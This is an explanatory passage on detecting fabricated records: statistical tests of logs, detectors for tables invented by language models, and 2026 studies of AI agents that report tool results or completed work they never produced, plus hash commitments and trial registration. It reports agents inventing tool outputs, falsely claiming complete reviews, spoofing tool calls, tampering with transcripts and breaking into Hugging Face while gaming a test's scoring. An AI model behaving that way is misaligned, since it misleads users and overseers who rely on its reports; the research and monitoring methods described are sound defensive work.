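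The share of flags that are correct depends heavily on how common fabrication is. If 200 of the 1,000 logs were fabricated, the same test would flag 160 of them and 40 honest ones, so 80 per cent of the flags would be correct. A flag is therefore more likely to be correct when an inspector already has a reason to suspect a particular crew than when the inspector screens every crew in the country.

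The auditor could also run a second test on the 65 logs flagged by the first. If it had the same error rates and its mistakes were unrelated to those of the first, it would flag about 13 fabricated logs and two or three honest ones. But the mistakes often are related, because an honest operator who writes up an inspection round from memory will enter rounded numbers all at once and set off both the digit test and the timing test.

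Running many tests and reporting only the worst result makes a false alarm more likely. A genuine log put through ten independent tests, each with a 5 per cent false alarm rate, has a 40 per cent chance of failing at least one. Gino made a similar accusation against the bloggers, saying they had picked the rows and measures that suited their case. An inspector can guard against this by choosing her tests before she opens the file.

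A flag is best treated as a reason to look for another record, such as the door-card entries for the same shift. Auditors sometimes treat near-identical reports the same way. Looking up 65 sets of door records is tedious but far less work than looking up 1,000, and an honest operator isn't harmed if the records show his visits.

### When a language model writes the numbers

These signs come from human habits and forgetfulness. A short program can draw last digits at random and give the results a believable scatter. A language model can write that program in seconds, or write the finished table directly.

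In *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results*, Keita and Homan (2026) gave readers a puzzle with two tables of results for programs that judge whether a text is positive or negative. They said that one table came from a real test and that a language model had invented the other.

| Model | Table A: accuracy | Table A: F1 | Table B: accuracy | Table B: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
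| BERT-base | 91.8 | 91.5 | 83.4 | 81.2 |
| RoBERTa-base | 93.2 | 93.0 | 76.9 | 74.6 |
| DeBERTa-v3 | 94.1 | 93.8 | 87.6 | 89.4 |
| The authors' own model | 94.7 | 94.5 | 91.3 | 87.0 |

(F1 is a score that combines the share of a program's flags that are correct with the share of relevant items it flagged.) Keita and Homan then revealed that both tables were invented. They conclude that a reader can't tell real results from fabricated ones by looking at a table.

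The puzzle illustrates the claim but doesn't test it, because neither table was real. In Table A, both columns rise steadily from top to bottom, and F1 is always 0.2 or 0.3 below accuracy. In Table B, a usually stronger model does worse than an older one, and one F1 score is higher than its accuracy. A reader who distrusts tidy results would reject Table A and wrongly accept Table B.

In *TAB-AUDIT*, Huang, Peng and Qu (2026) showed three computer science doctoral students 25 tables from real papers and 25 from papers that GPT-4o had invented. The students' area under the curve, which is the probability of judging a randomly chosen fake more suspicious than a randomly chosen real table, was 0.66, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. They did only somewhat better than guessing, though three people are too few for a reliable figure.

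Software did better. Huang and colleagues collected 1,012 recent papers on language processing and had GPT-4o write 976 false ones on similar topics. They noticed that a language model imitates the words in a table, such as headings and model names, more easily than the pattern of the numbers. Their main measure compares the two, using perplexity, which is high when a language model finds a text hard to predict:

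perplexity = exp(−average of log *p*)

Here *p* is the probability the model gave each successive piece of the text. The researchers calculate perplexity once for the table with its numbers blanked out and once for the digits alone. They subtract the first from the second to get *d*, then shrink it to sign(*d*) × log(1 + |*d*|) so that extreme values don't dominate. If the words have a perplexity of 5 and the digits 12, *d* is 7 and the score is log 8, or about 2.1. A high score means ordinary headings around unusual numbers.

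The invented numbers also tended to be too regular, with more repeated values, smoother rises and falls down a column, and fewer decimal places. Real tables more often included differences between other figures, such as the improvement over an older method. The software combined these features with the perplexity scores to flag papers, using a threshold set to give about 5 per cent false alarms.

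It worked much better on GPT-4o, whose papers it had learned from, than on GPT-5.2, a newer model that it had never seen. If 20 papers in 1,000 were fabricated, the published error rates would give these results:

| | Papers by GPT-4o | Papers by GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of fabricated papers it flags | 93% | 22% |
| Share of real papers it flags | 5.4% | 5.4% |
| Fabricated papers among the flags | 19 of 72 | 4 of 57 |
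| Chance that a flagged paper is fabricated | 26% | 8% |

The software ranks most GPT-5.2 papers as more suspicious than most real ones (area under the curve 0.88), but with false alarms limited to 5 per cent, it would miss nearly four in five of the GPT-5.2 papers. Huang and colleagues describe the detection rates as high for both GPT-4o and GPT-5.2, but they recommend the tool for choosing which papers to check by hand, not as proof of misconduct. Neither model was told to avoid detection, whereas a forger could run the software on his own table and keep changing it until it passed.

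The results also may not carry over to operating logs, because the tests covered tables in research papers. A log has hundreds of entries in time order, which gives a careless forger more chances to make mistakes and a program more chances to get details right. *The Novelty Horizon H_N* (2026) gives reason to doubt any test that relies on summary statistics. Someone can train or instruct a model to match the averages, spreads and correlations of real data, but only a tiny fraction of the very many datasets that share those statistics could have come from a real physical process.

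Tests of physical plausibility may remain useful for longer because a forger would need to know how the equipment behaves to pass them. If a pump's log shows flow rising while pressure, power and temperature stay constant, an engineer may know that it can't be right even when every column looks normal. The inspector also needs to know how the pump behaves, and a faulty sensor can produce the same contradiction in a genuine log.

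Realistic invented data also has legitimate uses. Privacy rules often keep researchers from using real patient data, so Barr, Quan and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models generating synthetic clinical datasets*, compared surgical records invented by GPT-4o with a real database. Such a dataset is honest if its makers label it as synthetic, and a detector that flags it is right about its origin but hasn't found fraud.

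*The Ghost Couple* (2026) reports that language models reuse the same invented names, which then spread across the web. "Elena Vasquez" and "Marcus Chen" appeared together on seven unrelated pages, from fiction to healthcare. The researchers also found 1,655 records by invented authors in nonexistent journals, with false publication dates. If an evaluation report names an "Elena Vasquez" as its reviewer, a reader might reasonably check that she exists. But real people have these names too, and a forger can ask the model for different ones.

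Partly fabricated records are even harder to detect. Huang and colleagues take the median score across a paper's tables, so their method can miss one suspicious table among several ordinary ones. The laboratory's employee could ask a model to invent his 40 scores with the same pass rate and scatter as the 160 real ones. If the model did this well, no test of the numbers would distinguish the two sets, and a reader would have to look for traces of the runs instead.

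## False records written by AI systems

If the laboratory's employee asks an AI agent to run the 40 missing tasks and enter the scores, the agent may return a full table without running any of them. This fabrication is easier to catch than scores the employee invented, because the harness usually stores each tool call and its output. In 2026, several research groups compared agents' reports with such transcripts over thousands of runs and found false reports of completed work from most of the models they tested.

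### How an agent comes to report work it did not do

A language model writes by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. To use a tool, it writes a request in a set format, for instance one that names a weather service and a city. The harness recognises the request, runs the tool and adds the output to the text, and the model continues from there. When the model stops making requests, its last message goes to the user as the report.

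When a text begins with a request to run tests, a report of success is a plausible ending, whether or not any test ran. Most harnesses don't compare that report with the tool outputs.

A false report can start with a tool that never ran, or with one that returned half the data and no error message. The agent may also stop early, for example after opening nine of thirty files, and write a summary as if it had finished the review.

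In *From FAIR to AWARE*, Kuznetsov, Pantiukhin and colleagues (2026) describe 28 incidents from four agent systems they built for earth science. In one session, a request for climate data failed and the system received an empty table. It then wrote a fluent answer with no climate-model data behind it and did not warn the user. After a failed download, other agents put random numbers in variables whose names suggested model output.

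In a literature review, an agent cited 21 DOIs, the permanent identifiers of publications, and 7 of them had never appeared in its search results. Some had formatting faults typical of identifiers that a model recalls from its training data. An unretrieved DOI might still belong to a real paper, but the agent had no source for it. Kuznetsov and colleagues now check every DOI against the sources the agent retrieved. These figures come from a single session, and the researchers warn readers not to infer rates from their collection.

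### Results from tools that never ran

Estimating how often AI systems fabricate requires many runs under the same conditions. In *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, Gurram (2026) gave 13 models tasks that needed simulated calendar, weather, medical or shopping tools. Ten models did 200 tasks each and three did 50 each. Gurram counted a run as fabricated if no tool output reached the agent but its final answer still asserted an action or result that only a tool could have supplied. Refusals, empty answers and statements of intent didn't count.

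The rate was zero for GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-7B, 11.0 per cent for GPT-4.1-mini, 38.5 per cent for Gemini-2.0-Flash and 42.5 per cent for Hermes-3-Llama-3.1-8B. GPT-4o completed only 50 tasks, so its true rate could be as high as 7 per cent. None of the 13 models is among the strongest of late 2026.

Much of the fabrication came from the design of the harness. Across the nine proprietary models, 469 runs had no tool call, and in 462 of those the model had written a tool request and a final answer in the same message. The harness checked for a final answer first, so it ended the run before the tool could start, and the user received the result the model had predicted. Qwen2.5-14B called tools in 61 per cent of runs in this harness and in 93.5 per cent through a native tool-calling interface. The rates therefore depend on both the model and the harness.

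Simulated tools might also have affected the results, so Gurram ran a pilot with real ones, including web search and a Python interpreter. Four OpenAI models each did the same 80 tasks once under each condition, giving 320 pairs of runs. They fabricated in 13.8 per cent of runs with simulated tools and 11.6 per cent with real ones. The difference of 2.2 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval from a fall of 5.6 to a rise of 1.2) was within the 10-point margin that Gurram had set in advance, but that margin is generous when the rate itself is about 14 per cent. GPT-4.1 fabricated 8.8 points less often with real tools, and the confidence interval extended to a fall of 17.2 points, past the margin, so Gurram could not treat the two conditions as equivalent for that model. The pilot also used different tasks from the main experiment.

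Taking the tools away altogether has a more drastic effect. In *AgentAM*, Ajenifujah and Barati Farimani (2026) built an agent on Claude Opus 4.5 that answers engineers' questions about printing metal parts with a laser. It calls software that makes predictions, such as how much molten metal will spatter. They asked it 145 questions, five times each. In 385 runs with the tools connected, a tool returned a spatter value and the agent reported one, and the two values matched every time.

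The researchers then removed the tools and kept the same instructions. In 80.4 per cent of the 725 runs, the agent wrote a fabricated tool call as text. In 17.5 per cent of all runs, it also made up a result and reported the invented values as the software's output, including a measure of the software's accuracy. In 62.9 per cent, it stopped after the call, so an engineer would have seen a line of code instead of an answer. The agent never stated that it had no access to the tools.

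The agent had instructions to use tools for every quantitative answer, which probably encouraged it to fake tool calls. With a neutral prompt, the fake calls disappeared, but the agent still gave unsupported predictions or recommendations in 90 per cent of the 505 runs that called for them. When instructed to admit that no software was available, it did so in 80 per cent of answers, but most of those answers still included estimates.

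The agent sometimes invented missing details even when its tools worked. When engineers asked for settings outside the range the software covered, the tool returned the adjusted settings but not the range. In 8 of 50 such runs, the agent made up a range. After the researchers added the range to the tool's output, the agent gave it correctly in all 50 answers.

### Half the data and no error message

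A failing tool can mislead an agent more than a missing one. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) tested four agents, running on Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.1-70B, DeepSeek-V4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, on 30 tasks with files, databases and a local web server. In each run they made one tool fail in one of nine ways, such as a locked database or a file the agent had no permission to read. Each task had another route to the answer.

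Across 2,100 runs, the agents answered correctly in 45.6 per cent and reported failure or gave no result in 37.1 per cent. In the remaining 17.3 per cent they asserted wrong or unsupported values, which Kaynar and colleagues count as fabrication. The fabrication rate ranged from 5.5 per cent for DeepSeek-V4 to 25.9 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B.

The kind of failure affected fabrication more than the choice of model did. When a tool returned only part of the data, agents fabricated in 38.3 per cent of runs. One agent received half of the rows, added them up and reported total revenue "across all rows" as 32,000 dollars, when the true figure was 48,750. When the system denied permission, agents fabricated in 15.3 per cent of runs and reported failure in 78.1 per cent. A further test on 27 of the tasks varied only what the failing tool returned. Agents fabricated in 35.2 per cent of runs with partial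 data, 19.8 per cent with an empty result and 16.0 per cent with an explicit refusal.

*Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) supports this with a separate test of 1,024 items and eight types of failure. Fabrication depended almost entirely on whether the tool's response signalled the failure, and very little on the subject or the question.

In runs where the failure was permanent, Kaynar and colleagues found that agents tended to invent an answer without first making repeated attempts.

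| Times the agent retried the failing call | Runs | Correct | Fabricated | Reported failure or gave no result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 1,322 | 45.1% | 20.7% | 34.3% |
| 2 | 84 | 19.0% | 11.9% | 69.0% |
| 3 or more | 129 | 10.9% | 7.0% | 82.2% |

The table doesn't show that retrying keeps an agent honest. It counts only retries of calls that visibly failed, and a call that returns half the rows appears to succeed. Runs with partial or corrupted data therefore fall mostly in the first row, where they produced about 154 of the roughly 274 fabrications. Without them, the rate in that row would be about 16 per cent. After a refusal, agents fabricated in 11 to 15 per cent of runs however often they retried. The main explanation seems to be that agents mistook incomplete data for complete data and had no reason to try again.

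### Complete reports of incomplete work

Agents also stop early when every tool works. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked 12 models to review sets of files, for example to audit the security of a billing service or check a collection of mathematical proofs. Each set was short enough for every model to take in at once. Each model did five jobs 20 times each, except Gemini 3.1 Pro, which refused three of them, leaving 1,140 runs. A program counted a file as touched if the agent had received at least one line found only in that file.

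Even by this lenient standard, the agents left at least one file untouched in 774 runs (67.9 per cent).

| What the agent told the user | Runs | Share of the 774 |
|---|---|---|
| It had reviewed everything | 409 | 52.8% |
| Nothing about the gap | 213 | 27.5% |
| The review was incomplete | 152 | 19.6% |

Smyth and colleagues count the first two rows as misleading, which together make up 80.4 per cent of the incomplete reviews. Only the first row consists of false statements, although the prompt asked the agents to report how they scoped the review. The misleading share ranged from 59.0 per cent for Claude Opus 5 to 96.2 per cent for GPT-5.6-luna.

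The false claims could have hidden real problems. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2 per cent of the defects the researchers had planted in the files, compared with 32.4 per cent for agents that touched every file. The rates may not apply to easier work, because the researchers made the tasks harder after simpler ones did not reliably produce false claims.

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, sampled 435 reports that coding agents had written for software developers on real projects. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 reports (37.24 per cent), and three or more in 57.

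A study of 339 claims that users had challenged and AI agents had then withdrawn or corrected found that in 69.3 per cent the agent had overstated what its work achieved. Only 13 claims (3.8 per cent) were wrong about whether or when an action took place, or what it changed. The sample leaves out false claims that no user noticed, but it suggests that agents more often exaggerate real work than invent it. One agent merged some code and did pass 225 tests, but it sent the result to the wrong place and reported "Done" when the developer had not received the change.

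The errors tend to favour the agent. In *AgentSWE* (2026), a test in which coding agents build or improve other agents, the transcripts contradicted nine final reports, all of which claimed completion, and none of the 21 that described partial completion or failure. This isn't very surprising, since an agent would have to finish a job and then deny it for one of those 21 to be false. Readers can therefore put more trust in an agent's report that it didn't finish than in a report that it did.

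### What developers and outside evaluators report

Developers knew about this problem before these experiments measured it. In April 2025 Neil Chowdhury and colleagues at Transluce, a research laboratory, published an investigation of truthfulness in a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3. Smyth and colleagues cite it as evidence that agents claim to have taken actions they never took. OpenAI traced o3's false claims to its training, in which graders had rewarded attempts that looked successful. It reported reducing them by training the model on impossible tasks and rewarding it for honestly admitting failure. In the file reviews, the later GPT-5.6 models still claimed a complete review in 48.4 per cent of the runs where their review was incomplete.

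By 2026 developers were covering the problem in their system cards, the documents they publish about a model's testing. According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic's cards for its Claude 5 models include scores for "false completion claims". In the card for Opus 5, which can delegate work to helper agents called subagents, Anthropic acknowledges that the model "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them". OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours in its coding traffic.

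METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, found more cheating on its hardest tasks and documented agents fabricating or misrepresenting their accomplishments. Tang and colleagues examined 20,574 real coding sessions and classed 22.58 per cent of the misalignment episodes they found as inaccurate self-reporting. The share of all sessions with inaccurate self-reporting could be much smaller.

### An unfounded report and a lie

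A report is unfounded if its writer had no result to support it. It is a lie if the writer also had information that the claim was false and made the claim to get the reader to believe it. Investigators can establish that a report is unfounded by comparing it with the transcript, but they need further evidence to establish that it is a lie. Smyth and colleagues defined overclaiming so that nobody has to infer intent.

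A reviewer can start with what the agent had received before it wrote the report. If an agent added up only half the rows in a table and had no sign that any were missing, its claim to have covered all rows was unfounded, but nothing suggests it lied. An agent that receives an error message and then reports success is harder to excuse, though it may have overlooked the message among hundreds of lines of output.

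Many models write out their reasoning before they act. A passage such as "the tests didn't run, but I'll say they passed" would be strong evidence of a lie, but its absence proves little, because written reasoning can omit what drove an answer. When Kaynar and colleagues had their agents act without written reasoning, fabrication rose from 17.3 to 25.6 per cent. The increase fits carelessness better than planned deception as the main cause, since planned deception might be expected to fall when agents have no room to plan.

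The investigator could also ask the agent, at the end of the same session, which files it had opened. If it correctly lists the nine it opened out of thirty, it had the information that its report contradicted. She could run the task again and tell the agent that someone will compare its report with the log. If false claims became much rarer, inattention alone would be a poor explanation, although the warning might make the agent more careful.

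The most telling cases are attempts to forge evidence, because plausible text completion doesn't explain an attempt to mislead a particular checker. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a security test broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, while trying to game the test's scoring. Smyth and colleagues cite METR's finding that agents which expected the scorer to inspect their transcripts tried out ways to tamper with those transcripts. At least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts contained clear evidence of spoofed tool calls.

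Training could lead a model to write false reports without any intent to deceive. A grader who sees only the final message may give a higher mark to a confident claim of completion than to an honest account of partial work, and training then reinforces such claims. Or the training tasks may have been so easy that the model always did the work it reported, so it never had to learn that reporting a task as finished is different from finishing it. Smyth and colleagues proposed both explanations but tested neither.

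To prevent false reports, developers need to know what causes them. When Kaynar and colleagues told their agents never to fabricate a value, the overall fabrication rate fell from 17.3 to 13.7 per cent, but with partial data it rose from 38 to 40 per cent. An agent can't report a gap it hasn't detected, so in such cases a tool that flags missing rows would probably help more than an instruction not to fabricate.

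### Tracing each claim to a tool output

In each method for catching false reports, the checker takes the transcript up to the report, splits the report into claims, and looks for a tool output that supports each one. The output must concern the same object, version and conditions as the claim.

In a hypothetical case, an agent tells the laboratory manager, "I ran all 200 tasks on the release version. It passed 61 per cent, and the grading code works."

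| Claim | What the transcript contains | Result |
|---|---|---|
| All 200 tasks ran | Outputs from 160 tasks | Contradicted |
| On the release version | Settings that name the previous version | Contradicted |
| 61 per cent passed | 98 passes out of 160 | True of 160 tasks on the wrong version |
| The grading code works | One test on one answer, which passed | Goes beyond the evidence |

A checker can do this by rule or with a second language model as judge. A rule is a fixed program, such as one that searches the tool outputs for every number in the report. It takes little compute, gives the same result each time, and is unaffected by a confident tone. But it would accept the 61 per cent, because that figure follows from the scores. A judge can detect that the figure refers to the wrong version, but it can also make mistakes.

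Rules tend to produce few false positives but miss many fabrications. Gurram compared the rule for fabricated runs with a model judge on all 734 runs without a tool call. The judge classified 96.4 per cent of the runs flagged by the rule as fabricated (precision), but the rule flagged only 66.3 per cent of the runs that the judge classified as fabricated (recall). No person had labelled these runs for fabrication, so Gurram calls the comparison provisional and treats the rule's rates as lower bounds. A second judge gave similar results, but both judges could make the same mistakes.

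A rule tuned to one pattern can fail on another. Ajenifujah and Barati Farimani wrote a filter that blocks an answer if no tool has returned a result and the text contains a tool call or a typical measurement. It blocked all 612 answers with fabricated calls and none of 29 legitimate answers, though with so few legitimate answers the true false-alarm rate could still be around 10 per cent. The answers from the neutral prompt contained no fabricated calls, and the filter blocked only 12 per cent of them.

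Rules can also flag ordinary text by mistake. Another of Gurram's checks stopped any answer with a number that appeared in no tool output. It stopped 62 answers, often wrongly, partly because it treated list numbers and parts of dates as results.

Model judges do badly if the question is too open. Kaynar and colleagues first had a model decide whether an agent's answer was fabricated. Of its 118 objections, 46 were to wrong answers and 39 to correct ones. They replaced it with a monitor whose code looks for the answer's main values in the tool outputs and recalculates sums, averages and counts. A model then checks only whether the agent answered the question asked. A model also watches the run after the first error and can send the agent advice.

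With this monitor, fabrication fell from 17.3 to 10.8 per cent and correct answers rose from 45.6 to 56.3 per cent. When the final check used program code alone, fabrication fell only to 13.4 per cent. On tasks with partial data, the full monitor reduced fabrication only from 38.3 to 32.1 per cent. It never acted in 224 of those 324 runs, because it starts work after an error and none occurred. Checking a total against the rows the agent received also can't reveal that half the rows are missing. The recalculation was sometimes based on a misreading of the task, which led the monitor to reject correct answers.

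Yang and colleagues made the fairest comparison of two judges, because they had human labels for each claim. One author annotated the claims in the sampled reports and another verified the annotations. The plain judge, GPT-6 Astra, received the report and transcript with a one-line request to find unfaithful claims. Their own tool, FaithDetector, used the same model but had it look for specific discrepancies, such as a test of an older version or a partial result presented as complete. The published rates imply these counts for 2,356 claims, of which 484 were unfaithful:

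| | Unfaithful claims found | Unfaithful claims missed | False alarms | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain judge | 289 | 195 | 78 | 78.75% | 59.71% |
| FaithDetector | 421 | 63 | 42 | 90.93% | 86.98% |

The structured judge missed about a third as many unfaithful claims and raised about half as many false alarms. Some of its false alarms occurred because it was too strict. For example, it rejected a claim that an installation had created a certain file because the agent never looked for the file afterwards, although that installation normally creates it. The same team wrote the labels and built the tool, so an outside test might find it less accurate.

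Gurram's rule has higher precision than either judge and lower recall than FaithDetector, but the figures aren't directly comparable because the rule had to detect one simple situation and its reference labels came from another model.

Gurram compared other rules and judges with human labels on the same 100 runs, but the three human labelers had marked whether each answer was correct, not whether the agent had fabricated it. Agreement was measured by kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A crude word-matching rule scored about 0, and model judges scored from 0.21 to 0.72, depending on the model and the wording of the prompt. A stricter program, which checked each run against the correct tool outputs, scored 0.53 on the 85 runs it could assess. The labelers had seen only descriptions of the tasks. In the 18 runs where they and the program disagreed,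 the correct outputs supported the program in 16 and the labelers in none, with two unclear. In eight of the 18, the agent had described a plausible result without running any tool.

In the file-review experiment, a program used the tool outputs to list the files that had reached the agent, and a judge then compared that list with the wording of the report. Only the judge had to interpret language, and because the judge never saw the transcript, a long and persuasive account in it couldn't influence the verdict.

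Every version of the method depends on a transcript that the agent can't forge. The metal-printing agent wrote its fabricated calls as text in its message, so a checker that searched the whole transcript for calls could have accepted them as real. The checker should therefore use only the calls that the harness executed and the outputs it received, provided that the harness recorded them all.

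## Commitments made before the result is known

The checks described so far all start from a finished record. A laboratory can make that record easier to check by publishing a commitment to its plan before the first run, so that nobody can quietly change the plan to suit the scores. In cryptography, a commitment is a published value that fixes a statement without revealing it.

A commitment is binding, meaning that the party who made it can't later pass off a different statement as the original. It is also hiding, meaning that nobody can work out the statement from the published value before that party reveals it. A sealed letter left with a solicitor has both properties. A letter kept in the writer's own desk stays private, but he can swap it. Pinning it to a noticeboard that the office photographs every day prevents the swap but lets everyone read the letter.

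### How a hash commitment works

The simplest commitment uses a hash:

c = H(r || m)

Here *m* is the statement, *r* is a random value, || joins the two end to end, and H is a hash function such as SHA-256.

1. **Commit.** The laboratory writes its plan *m*, has a computer generate *r*, and publishes *c*. It keeps *m* and *r* to itself.
2. **Reveal.** After the runs, it publishes *m* and *r*.
3. **Check.** Anyone can compute H(r || m) and compare the result with the *c* published earlier.

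The commitment is binding because the laboratory would need a second plan and random value with the same hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find one. The random value is there for hiding. Suppose *m* were just "Pass mark: 60 per cent" and the laboratory published H(m). A rival could hash the same sentence with every whole number from 0 to 100 and find the match in a fraction of a second. If *r* is 32 random bytes, she would also have to guess *r*, which has 2²⁵⁶ possible values. (In theory a hash function could resist collisions and still leak something about its input, so proofs of hiding treat its output as if it were random.)

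The laboratory needs a new *r* for each commitment. If it used the same one twice, revealing the first statement would let a reader test guesses at the second.

The length of *r* also has to be fixed beforehand. Suppose *r* is "9f3c1" and *m* is "5 runs". Joined, they make "9f3c15 runs", which the laboratory could later split into "9f3c" and "15 runs". The hash would match either way, so the commitment would not be binding.

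An honest laboratory can also fail its own check. In *A Black Box for Agentic Processes*, a proposal for recording the actions of AI agents, Brömme (2026) points out that two systems can write the same event as different bytes and so get different hashes. He recommends fixed rules for field order, character encoding and time format. A laboratory with one plan can instead keep the exact file it hashed. If it loses the file or *r*, it can't open the commitment, and a reader can't tell whether the loss was accidental or the laboratory is refusing to open it.

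### The laboratory commits on Monday

Suppose the laboratory publishes a commitment to its test plan on Monday, before the first run. The plan specifies the 200 tasks, the model version, the scoring code, a pass mark of 60 per cent and a single run. The laboratory reveals the plan on Friday along with its results.

| What the laboratory does after Monday | Does the revealed plan expose it? |
|---|---|
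| Drops ten hard tasks and reports on 190 | Yes, the plan lists 200 |
| Lowers the pass mark to 55 per cent | Yes |
| Changes the scoring code to accept partial answers | Yes, if the code is published or an outsider can inspect it |
| Tests an older version of the model | Only if the transcripts or settings name the older version |
| Runs the test five times and reports the best | No |
| Invents scores for 40 tasks | No |

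The first three actions change what the laboratory says it set out to do, and a reader can compare the old statement with the new one. The last three concern what staff did, which the plan can't record because it was written beforehand. Keita and Homan write that preregistration fixes the plan but doesn't constrain how it is carried out.

The unreported runs can greatly increase the chance of reaching the 60 per cent mark, even though the plan and the report both list one run. A model with a 57 per cent chance of passing each task will reach the mark in about 22 per cent of runs, but the best of five runs will reach it about 70 per cent of the time.

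A commitment can add to the temptation to fabricate. Without one, an employee who has only 160 scores at the deadline could report a 160-task test, which would be misleading but contain no invented scores. Once the laboratory has committed to 200 tasks, he has to admit a shortfall or invent the other 40 scores. A manager can reduce the pressure by accepting "160 of 200 run, 40 not run" as a result.

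Plans also change for good reasons. If staff find that the answer key for one task is wrong, they should publish a dated amendment that gives the reason, and keep the original commitment. Readers can then calculate the score with either key.

A commitment also does not show that Monday's run was the first. Staff could have run all 200 tasks the week before, seen a score of 61 per cent, and then committed to a pass mark of 60. A timestamp from an outside service would prove that the plan existed on Monday, but not that staff did not yet know the result.

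### Eight commitments, one of them true

Suppose a forecaster says she can predict how the model will do on three release tests. Each test is pass or fail, so there are eight possible outcomes. On Monday she publishes one hash per outcome, each in a different place. On Friday she reveals the *r* and *m* for the outcome that occurred and doesn't mention the other hashes.

The check succeeds because she did commit to that outcome before anyone knew it. A reader who has seen only one hash will think she had a one in eight chance of being right by luck, when she was certain to be right. The hiding property makes the trick possible, since nobody can tell that the seven unopened hashes contradict the eighth.

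A laboratory could commit to eight evaluation plans, each with a different selection of tasks, and reveal only the one that the model passed. If a model that should fail has an independent 5 per cent chance of passing under each plan, it will pass at least one of the eight about 34 per cent of the time.

A party can commit to eight different predictions and later open only the one that came true. A public register with a count prevents this if readers accept commitments only from that register. Each entry needs a number and the name of the party that made it, so that a reader shown one opened commitment can see the other seven. The register also needs a date by which each party must open its commitments, after which a reader can treat an unopened one as a failed prediction. The count is reliable only if each party registers under one name, because someone with eight names can still make eight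 predictions that look unrelated.

Alternatively, the party can commit to the whole set at once. If the forecaster has to put all her predictions in one document, she can't reveal one without revealing the rest. A laboratory that wants to run its test five times can list five runs in its plan, with the random seed for each (the number that fixes the software's random choices), and promise to report the average. If it then reports only four results, readers can see that one is missing. Readers still need a register to be sure there weren't several such documents, and unlisted runs will only come to light if an outside service counts them.

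### Heart trials before and after 2000

Medicine has the longest experience with public commitments. A clinical trial's investigators enter its design in a register, including the primary outcome, the one measure by which they will judge the treatment. The register is public, partly to inform patients and other researchers about the trial. The main American register, ClinicalTrials.gov, opened in 2000 under a 1997 law. For trials starting after 1 July 2005, the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) made registration before the first participant enrols a condition of publication in its members' journals.

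The rule deals with a medical version of the eight commitments. A heart trial may measure deaths, strokes, blood pressure, cholesterol and a dozen other things. If the investigators can choose the primary outcome at the end, they can pick whichever improved.

Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, looked for a change in the results of 55 large trials of drugs or dietary supplements for cardiovascular disease. The US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI) funded each trial at more than $500,000 a year.

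| | Published before 2000 | Published in 2000 or later |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 30 | 25 |
| Registered before publication | 0 | 25 |
| Significant benefit on the primary outcome | 17 (57%) | 2 (8%) |
| No significant effect | 12 | 22 |
| Significant harm | 1 | 1 |

In 12 of the 25 later trials, the treatment significantly improved a cardiovascular measure that the investigators had not declared as their primary outcome. Kaplan and Irvin infer that if those investigators had been free to choose their primary outcome afterwards, their results might have looked much like the earlier ones. That is a plausible account of how registration could work, but they had no evidence about how many of the earlier teams switched outcomes.

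They tested some rival explanations. New drugs look less impressive when compared with an effective older drug, but 60 per cent of the early trials and 64 per cent of the later ones used a placebo. Companies contributed money or medicines to 23 of the 25 later trials, which would be expected to push the results towards benefit.

A change in what the trials measured doesn't explain the fall in successes. Ten of the 17 early successes were on measures such as blood pressure, weight or the state of an artery, which usually respond sooner than death rates do, and only four of the later trials had a primary outcome of that kind. But among the trials on Kaplan and Irvin's list that counted deaths, heart attacks, strokes and similar events, 7 of 14 early ones showed a benefit, compared with 1 of 21 later ones.

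### Objections to crediting the register

Kaplan and Irvin say that their study can't establish cause. Many things changed around 2000, and usual heart care kept improving, so a new treatment had less benefit to add. David Gordon of the NHLBI made the same point in Scientific American's *15-Year-Old "Transparency" Effort Seems to Curb Dubious Biomedical Findings*. He said that death rates from heart disease were much higher in the 1970s, so the early trials may have been "low-hanging fruit".

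Kaplan and Irvin counted a trial as registered if its entry came before publication, which can be years after the trial began. Eighteen of the 25 later trials received their first funding before 2000, when the register didn't yet exist, so for most of these trials registration can't have been a commitment made at the start. Investigators may still have registered a trial before they knew the result. The trial of doxazosin, a blood pressure drug, was funded from 1993 and published in 2000, but it was blinded, so its investigators didn't know who received which drug while it was running.

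Two larger studies found weaker effects. *Association between trial registration and positive study findings* (Odutayo, Emdin and colleagues, 2017) examined 1,122 randomised trials published in December 2012, in all fields of medicine. Positive findings appeared in 60.9 per cent of the unregistered trials and 52.1 per cent of the registered ones. After adjustment for size, funding and quality of method, registered trials were 0.87 times as likely to report a positive finding (95 per cent confidence interval 0.78 to 0.98).

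They then separated the trials registered on time (no later than a month after the start) from those registered later. The ratio was 0.87 for the on-time trials and 0.88 for the late ones. If the early promise restrained investigators, the on-time trials should have differed more from the unregistered ones than the late trials did. The similarity suggests that teams that register at all also tend to report disappointing results. The evidence isn't decisive, since the interval for the on-time trials runs from 0.74 to 1.03.

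One weakness of such comparisons is that the registered and unregistered trials test different treatments. Dechartres, Ravaud and colleagues (2016), in *Association between trial registration and treatment effect estimates*, avoided this by comparing trials within the same meta-analysis, which pools trials of the same question. In the 32 meta-analyses that allowed the comparison, treatments tended to look better in trials registered late or not at all. The odds ratios in those trials were on average 0.81 times those in trials registered on time, where a lower ratio means a larger benefit. The interval, 0.65 to 1.02, just includes 1, which would mean no difference. The unregistered trials were also much smaller (a median of 87 participants against 242), and small trials often report larger effects for other reasons.

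*Association of trial registration with the results and conclusions of published trials* found that registered trials of new cancer drugs were as likely as unregistered ones to favour the drug. One explanation it offers is that sponsors registered the trials they expected to go well. When a register is optional, the missing entries may be the unfavourable ones.

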